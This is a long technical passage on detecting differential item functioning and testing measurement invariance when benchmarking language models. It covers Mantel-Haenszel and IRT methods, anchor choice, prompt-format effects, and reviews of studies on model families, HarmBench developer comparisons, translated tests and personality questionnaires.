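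To check whether chance could explain the result, the evaluator compares the tuned models' passes with the number expected if group made no difference. In the low band, 9 of the 40 models passed, so half of them, 4.5, should be tuned. The other bands give 9.5 and 15, which makes 29 expected passes against 35 observed. The test statistic is

χ² = (|35 − 29| − 0.5)² / 6.27 ≈ 4.8

where 6.27 is the variance of the tuned models' passes, added up over the bands, and 0.5 corrects for counting in whole numbers. The p-value is about 0.03.

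The standard error shows how precisely these 120 models measure the size of the DIF:

Var(ln α) = Σ { (R₁F₀ + αF₁R₀) × [R₁ + F₀ + α(F₁ + R₀)] / n² } ÷ { 2 × [Σ (R₁F₀ / n)]² }

For this item the variance is 0.18. Multiplying its square root, 0.42, by 2.35 gives a standard error of about 1.0 for MH D-DIF, so the 95% interval runs from −4.3 to −0.4. The formula in *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) has a 2 where ½ belongs, which doubles the standard error.

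Maeda and Lu set out the usual rule for classifying items, which combines size with statistical significance:

| Class | MH D-DIF, ignoring the sign |
|---|---|
| A, negligible | Below 1, or not significantly different from 0 |
| B, intermediate | At least 1 and significantly different from 0, but either below 1.5 or not significantly above 1 |
| C, large | At least 1.5 and significantly above 1 |

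The worked item belongs in class B, although its effect looks large. The estimate is 2.4 standard errors from 0 but only 1.4 from −1, and class C requires it to be at least 1.645 beyond −1 (a one-sided test at the 5% level). A version of the rule based on size alone, like the one in Briggs's tutorial, would put the item in class C. The full rule would do the same if each group had about 29 models per band instead of 20 and the pass rates stayed the same.

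With so few models, an item's class depends more on the sample than on the item. When the standard error is 1.0, an item needs an MH D-DIF of about 2 in absolute value to leave class A and about 2.6 to reach class C. An item with a true value of −1.5 would land in class A about two times in three, so an item may be classed as "negligible" only because the evaluator had too few models. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that, in human testing, the rule for class C often misses DIF even in large samples.

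Testing many items causes the opposite problem. A 5% threshold would flag about 20 items in a 400-item test with no DIF. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study of human test data, warns that when only about 5% of items are flagged, a sizeable share of those flags may be false. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, set a stricter threshold for a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. They simulated 5,000 sets of answers without DIF, recorded the largest test statistic in each set, and flagged only items whose statistic exceeded 95% of those maxima. The worked item, with a p-value of 0.03, would almost certainly not meet such a threshold in a long test.

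### Logistic regression

Logistic regression makes it possible to test for uniform and non-uniform DIF separately. The evaluator fits three equations to each item:

1. log odds of passing = b₀ + b₁ × ability
2. log odds of passing = b₀ + b₁ × ability + b₂ × group
3. log odds of passing = b₀ + b₁ × ability + b₂ × group + b₃ × ability × group

If equation 2 fits significantly better than equation 1, the item has uniform DIF, and exp(b₂) is the odds ratio between groups at equal ability. If equation 3 fits significantly better than equation 2, the DIF is non-uniform. The test statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood, a measure of how well the equation fits.

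For the worked item, with the three bands entered as categories, the odds ratio is again about 2.75. Adding the group term gives a statistic of about 6.0 (p ≈ 0.01), a little stronger than the Mantel-Haenszel result because this test makes no continuity correction. Non-uniform DIF is much harder to judge. The odds ratio in the high band is 1.26 times that in the low band, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.14 to 11, so 120 models are too few to detect even a large change in the advantage from weak models to strong ones.

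Regression can also use each model's exact ability estimate instead of a band. Models in the same wide band can still differ in ability, and this affects the comparison. Suppose the middle band covers scores from 40% to 60%, and the tuned models in it average 57% while the base models average 43%. If all the items are equally hard, this difference alone produces an odds ratio of about 1.76 on every item, or an MH D-DIF of −1.3. Narrower bands reduce the problem, but with few models they soon produce empty cells. Stewart and colleagues used three bands for their main test and repeated it with a logistic regression on continuous ability.

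### Item response theory and anchor items

Item response theory (IRT) estimates the ability of the models and the properties of the items together. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, write the chance of a correct answer to item *j* as

log odds of passing item *j* = aⱼθ + dⱼ + γⱼx

θ is the model's ability, aⱼ is the slope (how sharply the item separates strong from weak models) and dⱼ is how easy the item is. The group label x is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group, so γⱼ is the item's DIF. For the worked item, γⱼ would be about −1.0. The slope in the equation can also differ between groups, to allow for non-uniform DIF.

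A second part of the IRT model sets the reference group's average ability to 0 and estimates the focal group's average, β. The evaluator has to estimate β and all the γⱼ from the same answers, which requires a further assumption. Fitting each group separately does not avoid the problem, because software usually sets the average ability to 0 in each fit. If one group is truly 0.5 units more able, the difference then appears as a difference in difficulty on every item.

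Anchor items supply the missing assumption. The evaluator fixes γ at 0 for a few items that should work alike in both groups, and these items determine β. The other items can then go through a likelihood-ratio test, one at a time:

1. Fit the whole test with γⱼ = 0 for the item under study, and record the log-likelihood.
2. Fit it again with γⱼ free.
3. Calculate LR = 2 × (log-likelihood with γⱼ free − log-likelihood with γⱼ = 0).
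4. Compare LR with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, or two if the slope is also free to differ.

A likelihood-ratio statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level with one degree of freedom. If an anchor item itself has differential item functioning (DIF), β will be wrong, and the test will flag too many items without DIF and miss too many with it.

To choose anchor items, evaluators of language models can run each item in both completion and chat format and look for those on which neither group's pass rate changes much. School testers usually have no equivalent method. These items are good candidates if they are moderately difficult, because an item that every model passes or every model fails will also look stable but can't distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. A stable item can still have DIF for other reasons, such as one group having seen the question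 in training.

### Cleaning the matching score

An evaluator who hasn't chosen anchor items usually matches models on their total score over all items, some of which may have DIF. Suppose base models' pass rates are 20 points too low on a fifth of the items. Their total scores are then 4 points too low, so the evaluator matches them with weaker tuned models. As a result, the items with DIF seem to disadvantage base models less than they really do, and the items without DIF seem to favour base models.

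Purification, which test developers also call refinement, tries to remove the faulty items from the matching score:

1. Calculate the matching score from all the items and test each item for DIF.
2. Recalculate the score without the flagged items. When testing a flagged item, put that item back in, because leaving it out can create false DIF if the groups differ in ability.
3. Test every item again with the new score.
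4. Repeat until two rounds in a row flag the same items.

An alternative that Briggs describes in the software package lordif keeps the flagged items but estimates their difficulty separately for each group. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, used a fixed three rounds of purification for families of language models. They sorted the items into sets by subject and difficulty, and in each round kept the half of each set with the least DIF, so that purification did not change the balance of the test.

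Purification can also make detection worse. Zwick found that it helps when most of the DIF runs in one direction but can hurt when the faulty items favour the two groups about equally, since their effects on the total then largely cancel. Zwick advises purifying if nothing is known about the likely pattern. Zwick, Ye and Isham (2013) later warned, in the simulation study *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures*, against assuming that purification always makes the results more accurate. The outcome can also depend on which items the evaluator starts with, and the final p-values do not account for the uncertainty in choosing the anchors.

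### Estimating every item's DIF at once

Regularised methods look for the anchors and estimate the DIF in one step. They choose the values that minimise

−log-likelihood + λ × Σ |γⱼ|

The second term penalizes DIF. As λ increases, more of the γⱼ become exactly 0, and the items with γⱼ = 0 serve as anchors. The evaluator fits the IRT model with several values of λ and selects one using a criterion that balances fit against complexity. This procedure, a form of LASSO, does not provide valid p-values, and its results can depend on how the evaluator chose λ.

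Chen and colleagues found a way to get both estimates and p-values. They first treat an arbitrary item as the anchor, which gives provisional estimates of γⱼ and aⱼ. They then look for the shift *c* that makes the total DIF as small as possible:

minimise Σ |γⱼ − aⱼc| over *c*

If all slopes equal 1, the best *c* is the median of the provisional γ values. In one of their examples, eight of ten items have no DIF and two have γ = 1. The median is 0, so the method flags only those two.

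All these methods assume that DIF is sparse, meaning that most items are free of it. With equal slopes, the method of Chen and colleagues works if more than half the items are free of DIF. If the steepest slope is twice the shallowest, the method is guaranteed to work if more than two-thirds are. School tests usually meet the sparsity assumption because item writers try to avoid DIF and reviewers remove the faulty items that remain.

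*DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) extends regularisation to cases where the group labels are also missing, and infers the groups from the answers. This could help with closed models whose training history is secret, though it is even harder to do with a small sample. For the standard methods, the free R package *difR* covers the Mantel-Haenszel test, logistic regression, purification and LASSO.

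### What a flag does and does not mean

Differential item functioning (DIF) is evidence that an item measures something besides what the matching score measures, but the test may be meant to cover that too. Maeda and Lu trained a language model to predict DIF from the wording of 42,180 school test items. Many of the words it linked to DIF came from minor topics that the tests were designed to cover. A medical model would likewise pass more anatomy questions than its total on a general science test predicts. Removing those questions would leave some of the knowledge that the model's developers added untested.

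Matching on a narrower score, such as the total over the biology items, can make such flags disappear. Stewart and colleagues eliminated most of their flags this way, but they caution that narrower scores can hide real differences between groups because they are calculated from the same items being tested.

With language models, the evaluator can check a flagged item more directly by rerunning it in another format. If the gap between matched groups disappears, the format probably caused it. If the gap remains, that suggests the cause is the question's content or one group's training data, which may have included the question itself.

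### A cost that falls on every item

DIF analysis has a blind spot where prompt format is concerned. Suppose chat format lowers the effective ability of every base model by *c* units on every item. The DIF on item *j* is then γⱼ = −aⱼc, and for a base model the equation becomes

log odds = aⱼθ + dⱼ − aⱼc = aⱼ(θ − c) + dⱼ

The right-hand side is the equation for a model of ability θ − c on an item without DIF. Three items with a slope of 1 show the result:

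| Item | Tuned model, ability 1 | Base model, ability 1, format cost 1 | Base model, ability 0, no cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (d = 1) | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| Middling (d = 0) | 73% | 50% | 50% |
| Hard (d = −1) | 50% | 27% | 27% |

The last two columns are identical, so adding items or models cannot distinguish them as long as all models take the test in one format. In a likelihood-ratio test, the format's effect on the base model appears as a lower β. The Mantel-Haenszel test matches the hampered base model with tuned models of ability 0, which pass each item just as often, so the odds ratio is 1. The analysis therefore flags no items, even though measurement invariance fails on all of them.

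Anchor items help only if the format does not make them harder for base models, and methods that assume few items have DIF can choose the wrong anchors when the format affects most items. In a reversed version of the example from Chen and colleagues, the format makes eight of ten items 1 unit harder for base models and does not affect the other two. A method that minimizes total DIF treats the eight as unaffected, lowers the base models' estimated ability by 1, and flags the other two as unfairly easy for them. Deleting those two would remove the only fair items in the test.

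The format can also lower base models' log odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every item while the items' slopes differ. Some DIF then appears, but it can have the wrong sign. Suppose the drop is 1 on each of three items with slopes of 0.5, 1 and 2, and the evaluator uses the second as the anchor. The first item then seems to disadvantage base models by 0.5 and the third seems to favour them by 1, although the format hurt them equally on all three.

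A DIF report that flags no items therefore shows only that a format affects the groups in the same proportion across the test. This seriously limits its use in comparing base and tuned models, because an unfamiliar chat template surrounds every question and is likely to lower scores on many of them.

### Giving the same model both formats

Such an effect is hard to measure directly in people. Schmitt, Holland and Dorans (1992), in *Evaluating Hypotheses About Differential Item Functioning*, divide studies of the causes of DIF into observational studies of items already in use and randomised studies of items written for the purpose. Even a randomised study has to allow for people remembering earlier items. Chen and colleagues explain in their review of IRT that classical test theory removes this problem by assumption, defining the true score for someone who forgets the items after each repetition.

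A language model run in fresh sessions has no such memory and does not tire, so the evaluator can compare its results in the two formats item by item. Write the effect of a format on a group as φ:

log odds = aⱼθ + dⱼ + φ(group, format)

Subtract one format from the other for the same model and item, and ability and difficulty cancel:

log odds in chat − log odds in completion = φ(group, chat) − φ(group, completion)

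A shift that was invisible within one format is now the only thing left.

The evaluator can estimate it from the models whose result changes. Here are invented counts for one item, with 60 models per group:

| | Pass only in completion | Pass only in chat | Same result in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 12 | 4 | 44 |
| Tuned models | 6 | 12 | 42 |

Switching to chat changes the base models' log odds by ln(4/12) = −1.10 and the tuned models' by ln(12/6) = +0.69. The difference, 1.79, is the model-by-format interaction for the item, now measured in log odds and averaged over groups of models. Its standard error is 0.76, so a single item gives only a rough estimate. If the shift is about the same on all items, adding up the counts over the whole test gives a much more precise estimate. The evaluator can also calculate the change for each item separately to see whether the effect is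 uniform or concentrated in a few items.

The paired runs still don't provide a neutral baseline. If tuned models lead by 0.3 units in completion format, the shift of 1.79 puts them about 2.1 ahead in chat format. No DIF statistic can show which lead reflects true ability, because that depends on the claim the comparison has to support.

### Few models, shared parents and uneven abilities

The methods above come from school testing, where samples are large. Maeda and Lu say that DIF analysis needs at least hundreds of examinees per group for each item, if not thousands, and their items had on average more than 1,300 girls and as many boys. Stewart and colleagues had 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, or about seven and four per ability band if spread evenly over three bands. They chose the simpler tests partly because nobody has shown that group-specific IRT estimates or anchor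 selection work with so few models, but they add that the simpler tests also have problems at this size.

A longer test does not make up for a shortage of models. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) reports simulations in which adding items made IRT estimates of ability more accurate but did little for the estimates of the items themselves, which needed more models. In the same study, the package py-irt gave markedly worse estimates than the alternatives, and mirt was sometimes unstable. Running each model many times at random settings gives a better estimate of how often that model passes an item, but it does not increase the number of models in the group.

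Public collections contain thousands of models, and Zheng and Yang started with between 1,823 and 5,000 for each benchmark. But many such models are descendants of the same few parents and tend to share mistakes. If each family contributes *m* models, and their results on an item correlate at *r* after matching, the variance grows by roughly

1 + (m − 1) × r

If the 60 models in each group of the worked example came from six families of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within each family, the variance of MH D-DIF would be 3.7 times as large. Each group would provide about as much information as 16 independent models. The standard error would rise from 1.0 to 1.9, and the value of −2.4 would no longer be significant.

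Shared parents can also make a comparison more precise. If each tuned model's own base version is in the other group, the quirks the two share partly cancel. The standard formulas ignore both effects, but an evaluator can account for them by resampling whole families, base and tuned versions together, although an interval based on six families is rough.

Zheng and Yang limited the influence of related models by including at most five per family from any one owner, meaning the company or person who published them. They also kept each owner's models in the same half of the data, used one half to choose low-DIF items and scored the models in the other half. An owner's models therefore cannot influence which items are used to score them, but the halves are not fully independent, because owners in different halves may have tuned the same Llama model.

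Most IRT software also assumes that abilities follow a normal distribution, but a set of language models can easily have a cluster of small models, a cluster of large ones and a gap between them. The spread of abilities often reflects the evaluator's choice of models. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026), for instance, used 12 models chosen to cover a wide range, from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters. Zheng and Yang cite work by Jiang and colleagues in which standard IRT estimates could become unreliable with few models or non-normal abilities.

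Human abilities are not always normally distributed either. Lee (2026), in *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?*, fitted 504 sets of test and questionnaire data twice, once with a normal distribution and once with a flexible one. In more than half of them, the two distributions differed by at least 10 percentage points somewhere on the scale, and in nearly a fifth by at least 20. The effects on item estimates, predicted answers and individual scores varied, and the three did not all change together.

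Lee's procedure is also a practical check for language models. If an item's DIF changes noticeably when the evaluator replaces the normal distribution with a flexible one, the flag is unreliable. The Mantel-Haenszel test makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, so it provides a second check if enough models from both groups fall in the same score bands. If the strongest base model scores below the weakest tuned one, the test has no models to match, and any estimate of DIF depends entirely on the IRT equation.

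## What invariance tests on language models have found

Researchers have tested for DIF between model families, developers and translations of the same questions. No published study appears to have tested for it between base and instruction-tuned models, or between completion and chat versions of a test. The evidence on prompt format is therefore indirect, but it shows how much DIF can affect a ranking and how easily a choice made during the analysis can make DIF disappear.

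### Model families on five benchmarks

Zheng and Yang looked for DIF between five families of open models: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi. They used answers to MMLU, MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks), HellaSwag (choosing the sensible ending of a passage) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). They estimated each model's abilities without using the family labels, then measured how much easier or harder each item was for each family than those abilities predicted. An item's DIF was the spread of these family effects:

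D = effect for the most favoured family − effect for the least favoured family

The researchers discussed in the previous section kept the half of the items with the least DIF, balanced by subject and difficulty, and used them to score models from other owners. The overall ranking hardly changed. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.900 and 0.948. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of pairs of models from different families switched order.

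Close pairs were much less stable. Zheng and Yang counted two models as near-tied if they came from different owners and families and their full scores differed by at most 1 percentage point. Some of these pairs would switch order on any shorter test, because a 1-point gap comes from only a few questions. To allow for this, the researchers also drew 1,000 random halves of each benchmark, with the same weights and the same number of items from every subject and difficulty level as the low-DIF half.

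| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on low-DIF items | Reversed on a typical random half | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 |

On MMLU-Pro, 145 of the 308 pairs reversed order on the low-DIF half, compared with 57 on a typical random half. On every benchmark except WinoGrande, none of the 1,000 random halves reversed as many pairs as the low-DIF half did. WinoGrande is the shortest of the five, with 1,267 questions, which probably explains why even random halves reversed a third of its near ties.

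Zheng and Yang tested whether the excess arose because the low-DIF items were worse at separating strong models from weak ones. They used random halves that matched the low-DIF items in this respect too, and an excess of 14.2 to 24.0 points remained in the four benchmarks. The excess also remained when they estimated ability by a different method, but the range changed to 7.5 to 23.1 points.

Part of the effect is unrelated to family, because near-tied pairs from the same family also changed places more often than on random halves, by 10.2 to 10.5 points in the four benchmarks. The excess for pairs from different families was 6.7 to 18.0 points higher, and only this difference can count as an effect of family. Removing high-DIF items must also change the test in some other way, perhaps by leaving fewer questions on specialised topics.

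The DIF was moderately repeatable. When Zheng and Yang estimated it separately from two sets of owners, the family effects correlated at 0.31 to 0.59, depending on the benchmark. Between 31.5% and 38.5% of the items in the top fifth for DIF in one set were also in the top fifth in the other, compared with 20% expected by chance. WinoGrande's DIF was also repeatable, but it did not change the ranking.

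No one has identified what the high-DIF items have in common. Two language models labelled the content of 250 of them and 250 matched controls without being told which were which, and no type of content was reliably more common in either set. No family gained on every benchmark when the low-DIF items replaced the full test.

These results are a good reason to distrust a half-point lead between models from different families. They do not show that the low-DIF ranking is correct, and Zheng and Yang say the results do not justify deleting items. Zheng and Yang also took the family labels from the models' names. These labels reflect a mix of architecture, training data and the habits of the people who upload models, so the study cannot isolate the effect of training history.

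### Developers on a test of refusal

HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests for testing whether a model complies or refuses. Stewart and colleagues analysed HarmBench results for 81 models from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. They also considered three other datasets from the leaderboard, but models passed 92% to 94% of the items in those, which left too little variation to analyse. The pass rate on HarmBench was 67%. Two language models graded every reply, and Stewart and colleagues counted a pass only when both gave full marks.

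The 398 usable items consisted of 199 standard items, which make a harmful request directly, 99 contextual items, which place the request in a longer scenario, and 100 copyright items, which ask for protected text. The researchers compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, matching them on all the items together and then on each type separately.

| Items used for matching and tested | Flagged by Mantel-Haenszel | Flagged by logistic regression |
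|---|---|---|
| All 398 | 13 | 17 |
| 199 standard | 0 | 2 |
| 99 contextual | 1 | 0 |
| 100 copyright | 0 | 0 |

An analysis that relies on a single overall score can produce flags when the test measures more than one trait. Suppose a test has 300 harmful requests and 100 copyright items. Model A passes 70% of the requests and 30% of the copyright items, while model B passes 60% of both. Both models pass 60% overall, so the analysis treats them as equal, but B passes twice as many copyright items as A. If A's pattern is typical of one developer and B's of another, the analysis will flag the copyright items, even though each may be a good measure of how a model handles protected text.

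HarmBench seems to measure more than one trait. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them from the rest. The prediction error (log loss) was 0.322 for their best equation with a single trait and 0.258 for an equation with one trait for each type of item. The traits for standard and contextual items correlated at 0.785, but the copyright trait correlated with them at 0.451 and 0.603. The researchers suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it, which has little to do with judging a request harmful.

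The developers' models may still differ even when the flags disappear under separate matching. Suppose one developer trains its models not to print song lyrics. They will pass more copyright items, which will raise their copyright scores. Matching on that score then pairs them with the other developer's models that are equally good at refusing such requests. The two groups pass each item about equally often, so the items aren't flagged even though the training made a real difference.

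The same thing would happen if a prompt format hampered base models only on, say, long scenarios, and an evaluator matched models on long scenarios alone. The evaluator would find nothing wrong. Narrow matching is therefore better for checking whether an item is odd compared with others of its type, and a broad score is better for checking whether a whole type of item puts one group at a disadvantage. Stewart and colleagues reported the flags under both, which lets readers see how much the results depend on the choice of matching score.

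They also matched models within HarmBench's seven subject areas. Two flags remained in cybercrime under Mantel-Haenszel and four under logistic regression, so mixing different types of harm may not explain every difference between the developers. The remaining flags are weak evidence either way because there were so few models and many of them were related.

A comparison of closed and open-weight models is a real example of the blind spot described in the previous section. The closed models averaged 0.776 on HarmBench and the open ones 0.507, yet the researchers flagged no items under any matching score. The closed models may really refuse more, but a disadvantage that lowered the open models' scores equally on every item would give the same result.

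### The same questions in other languages

Translating a test changes the prompt but not the model, so it is a closer parallel to a change of format. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave 102 models 250 school mathematics problems from MGSM in 11 languages. They also gave 103 models 400 questions from Global MMLU in seven languages. All the models were instruction-tuned and had fewer than 20 billion parameters. The groups in this analysis are the language versions, and the same models took every version.

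The DIF test had four steps:

1. Estimate the difficulty of every item separately in each language.
2. Choose as anchors the quarter of the items whose difficulty rank changed least across languages.
3. Use the anchors to put each language's difficulties on the English scale.
4. Test whether each remaining item is still harder or easier than in English.

| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Items with significant DIF, average over languages | 48.3% | 31.8% |
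| Lowest and highest language | 34% and 63% | 21% and 69% |
| Average shift in difficulty, in log odds | 1.14 | 1.50 |

Across both tests, the shifts changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points on average, and by about 38 points on the flagged items. Swahili had the highest rate of DIF on Global MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest rate on MGSM.

Some of the flags may be false. The significance test appears to treat the models as independent test-takers, although many open models share a parent model. Global MMLU has only about 67 questions in each of its six subject areas, which leaves about 17 anchors per area. Even so, shifts of this size would be hard to explain by chance alone. A flagged item may be poorly translated, or it may cover a topic that was rare in the models' Swahili training text. Dhar and colleagues recommend retranslating or removing such items,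 which would help with poor translations but hide gaps in topic coverage.

The order of items from easy to hard was fairly similar across languages. On MGSM, agreement between languages on this order was 0.54, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means the same order in every language. Agreement on the items' slopes, which measure how sharply each item separates strong models from weak ones, was only 0.18 to 0.19. If a change of format has a similar effect, slopes estimated in completion format may be a poor guide to the same items in chat format, and DIF methods that rely on those slopes may be unreliable too.

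Step 3 removes any difficulty that a language adds equally to all questions, so the 48.3% and 31.8% reflect only differences that vary by question. The same steps, if used to compare chat and completion formats, would remove any disadvantage that base models have across all questions.

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave models questionnaires in Chinese and English and subtracted each model's answer to an item in one language from its answer in the other. This keeps the general shift, and it resembles the paired comparison of formats in the previous section. The researchers note that it is not conventional DIF analysis, since it does not match the models on a trait. They separately counted the items that a model answered in only one language. Such a count would be useful with base models, which can fail to answer a chat prompt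 at all.

### The ladder of invariance

Questionnaires usually have rating scales in place of right and wrong answers, so psychologists tend to test their invariance with a factor model:

answer to item *i* = αᵢ + λᵢ × trait + error

The intercept αᵢ is the average answer of someone whose trait score is 0, and the loading λᵢ is how strongly the answer depends on the trait. An item has uniform DIF if its intercept differs between two groups, and non-uniform DIF if its loading differs. As Thissen has pointed out, invariance in a factor model and the absence of DIF are essentially the same idea, but researchers who use factor models usually test all the loadings or all the intercepts together, while DIF analysts test one item at a time.

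The tests form a ladder, and each rung keeps the requirements of the one below:

| Rung | What must be the same in every group | What researchers usually take it to permit |
|---|---|---|
| Configural invariance | Which items load on which trait | Saying that the questionnaire has the same structure in each group |
| Metric invariance | The loadings | Comparing how strongly the trait relates to other things |
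| Scalar invariance | The intercepts | Comparing the groups' averages |

To test a level of invariance, researchers fit the model once with the parameters free to differ between groups and once with them held equal. If the fit is much worse with them held equal, that level of invariance does not hold. The criteria can be strict. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026), which compares countries, required the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit, to change by less than 0.02 for metric invariance and less than 0.01 for scalar invariance, with similar limits on two other measures. One version of its analysis first dropped every country where the factor model did not fit well when tested on that country alone.

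*Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (2017) states the usual rule for comparing averages: observed scores require scalar invariance, while estimates of the trait require at least partial scalar invariance, with two or more equal intercepts per trait. The study's questionnaire reached full metric but not full scalar invariance, so the researchers relied on partial scalar invariance.

Like DIF analysis, a test of scalar invariance cannot detect a format effect that lowers a group's answer to every item in proportion to that item's loading. The effect looks the same as a lower group average on the trait, so the group passes the test.

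### Why personality tests fail before the ladder begins

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with two questionnaires on the Big Five, the five traits psychologists most often use to describe personality. Such questionnaires contain pairs of opposite statements, like "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted", and someone who agrees with one should disagree with the other.

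The researchers measured how much a respondent agrees with statements regardless of their content. They reversed the scores for statements describing the opposite of a trait, so that a high number always meant more of the trait, then subtracted the average for those statements from the average for the others. The result should be close to 0, as it was in a sample of about a million people. On a five-point scale, it was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. About 11% of people had a higher result than GPT-4.

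For the other questionnaire, the BFI-2, the researchers told each model to answer as 100 different fictional people. In human data, the 60 items fall into five groups, one per trait, but none of the models' answers showed this pattern. A factor model with all five traits had a CFI of at most 0.58 for GPT-4, 0.36 for GPT-3.5 and 0.32 for Llama 2. Researchers usually want at least 0.95.

This model doesn't fit people well either. Sühr and colleagues report a CFI of 0.71 for human answers to a similar questionnaire. A more detailed model, which splits each trait into three parts and allows for a general tendency to agree, showed a clearer contrast. It fits human answers acceptably or nearly so, but the calculation never reached a solution with the language models' answers.

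Comparing loadings or intercepts across groups makes sense only if the factor model fits within each group. The personality questionnaires failed this requirement, so Sühr and colleagues could not begin the multi-group tests for metric or scalar invariance. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how closely the answers to a set of items go together, would not have revealed the problem. It was as high as 0.94 for Llama 2, well above the usual minimum of 0.7. Later papers sometimes cite what appears to be an earlier version of this study as Dorner and colleagues (2023), so the two should not count as separate evidence.

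The fictional people were necessary because factor analysis needs variation, and without them each model gave nearly the same answers every time. The analysis therefore describes how one model plays many roles, and a group of different models might give a different result. The worked example in *Position* has the same limitation. It took 100 samples from GPT-4 and found that an item about being inventive loaded on open-mindedness at 0.25, compared with 0.60 in people. Squaring these loadings shows that the trait explains about 6% of the variation in GPT-4's answers to the item and 36% of the variation in people's. Both studies used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so they are weak evidence about current models.

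Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, treated different models as the test-takers and wrote the items for them. The questionnaire had 300 items about habits such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers, and each of the 25 models answered it 30 times. The five traits that emerged were nearly identical in the two halves of the data, but a factor model that assigned each item only to its own trait fit poorly, with a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.528. The verbosity trait also changed a good deal when Contreras left out OpenAI's four models, which suggests that its items may work differently for models from different developers.

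The form of the items mattered even more in this study. Contreras measured the same habits with direct statements, such as ones beginning "I tend to", and with short scenarios that offered four courses of action. The models' rankings on the two forms were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. Each habit had only five scenarios, compared with 20 statements, and scores from so few items can be too noisy to correlate with other measures. Even so, someone who used only one form could not have seen that the ranking depended on it.

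Neither form can replace observing how the models behave. Contreras had people rate the models' replies, and the models' descriptions of themselves correlated with these ratings at only 0.09 on average. Scores from language models judging the same behaviour correlated at 0.51 with the human ratings, so the replies did contain stable differences that observers could see.

### How much of an answer comes from the prompt

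Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, measured how prompt format affects answers to questionnaires. They tested 13 instruction-tuned models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the Big Five Inventory and on a questionnaire about darker traits such as narcissism. Each model answered as five fictional people. They wrote or collected five versions, intended to mean the same, of each of four parts of the prompt (the description of the person, the task instruction, the item and the symbols for the answer options). That gives 5⁴ = 625 prompts for each person and item.

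For every prompt they recorded the probabilities of the five answers, and they measured the distance between two prompts as the number of steps on the scale by which probability has to move to turn one set into the other. On the Big Five Inventory, the average distance between prompts with the same meaning was between 0.50 and 1.05 steps, depending on the model. They then divided the variation into parts:

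artefact share = variation due to wording, instruction and symbols ÷ (that variation + variation due to the person described)

An artefact share above 50% means that changes that should not matter moved the answers more than a change of personality did. This happened on a substantial proportion of items, including some for the 14-billion-parameter models, although larger models generally did better. The artefact share also depends partly on which people are described. If their descriptions contain little information about a trait such as neuroticism, the model has little basis for answering differently for each person, and the artefact share will be high however good the model is.

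In most models, changing the task instruction or the option symbols affected the answers more than rewording the item or the description did. Qwen models were especially sensitive to the instruction and Llama models to the symbols. This is a model-by-format interaction, since switching from numbers to letters would change the Llama models' answers more than the Qwen models'. Schwager and colleagues tested no base models, and they read the answers from token probabilities, which can indicate a different answer from the one a model writes.

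Format can have a small effect because the model is ignoring parts of the prompt. This happened with Llama 3.2 1B, where some parts of the prompt had almost no effect, but the persona assigned to the model had almost no effect either. An evaluator looking for formats that leave scores unchanged should therefore also check that the scores respond to something that ought to change them.

### Whether a comparison needs invariance at all

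The usual view is that groups must pass an invariance test before being compared. Cole and Lacey (2023), in *Algorithms for Measurement Invariance Testing*, warn that measuring groups unequally biases the conclusions, and *Position* calls invariance a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. Some psychometricians disagree. Robitzsch and Lüdtke argued in 2023 that meaningful group comparisons do not require full, partial or approximate invariance, and in 2024 Funder and Gardiner objected to the weight cross-cultural psychology gives the requirement.

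A failed test of scalar invariance does not necessarily invalidate a comparison of group averages. Suppose a questionnaire has 20 items, and one group's intercept is 0.6 lower on one of them. With thousands of respondents, the test may well fail, but the group's average falls by only 0.03, so a gap of 0.5 between the groups would remain almost unchanged. Now suppose that all 20 intercepts are 0.2 lower and the loadings are equal. The group's average falls by 0.2, but the test passes because it detects only bias that differs between items.

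Researchers usually drop every item that fails, which leaves a narrower test. Two groups may then pass an invariance test on the remaining items only because the items on which they really differ are gone. If so, a ranking based on the remaining items no longer reflects what the researchers set out to compare.

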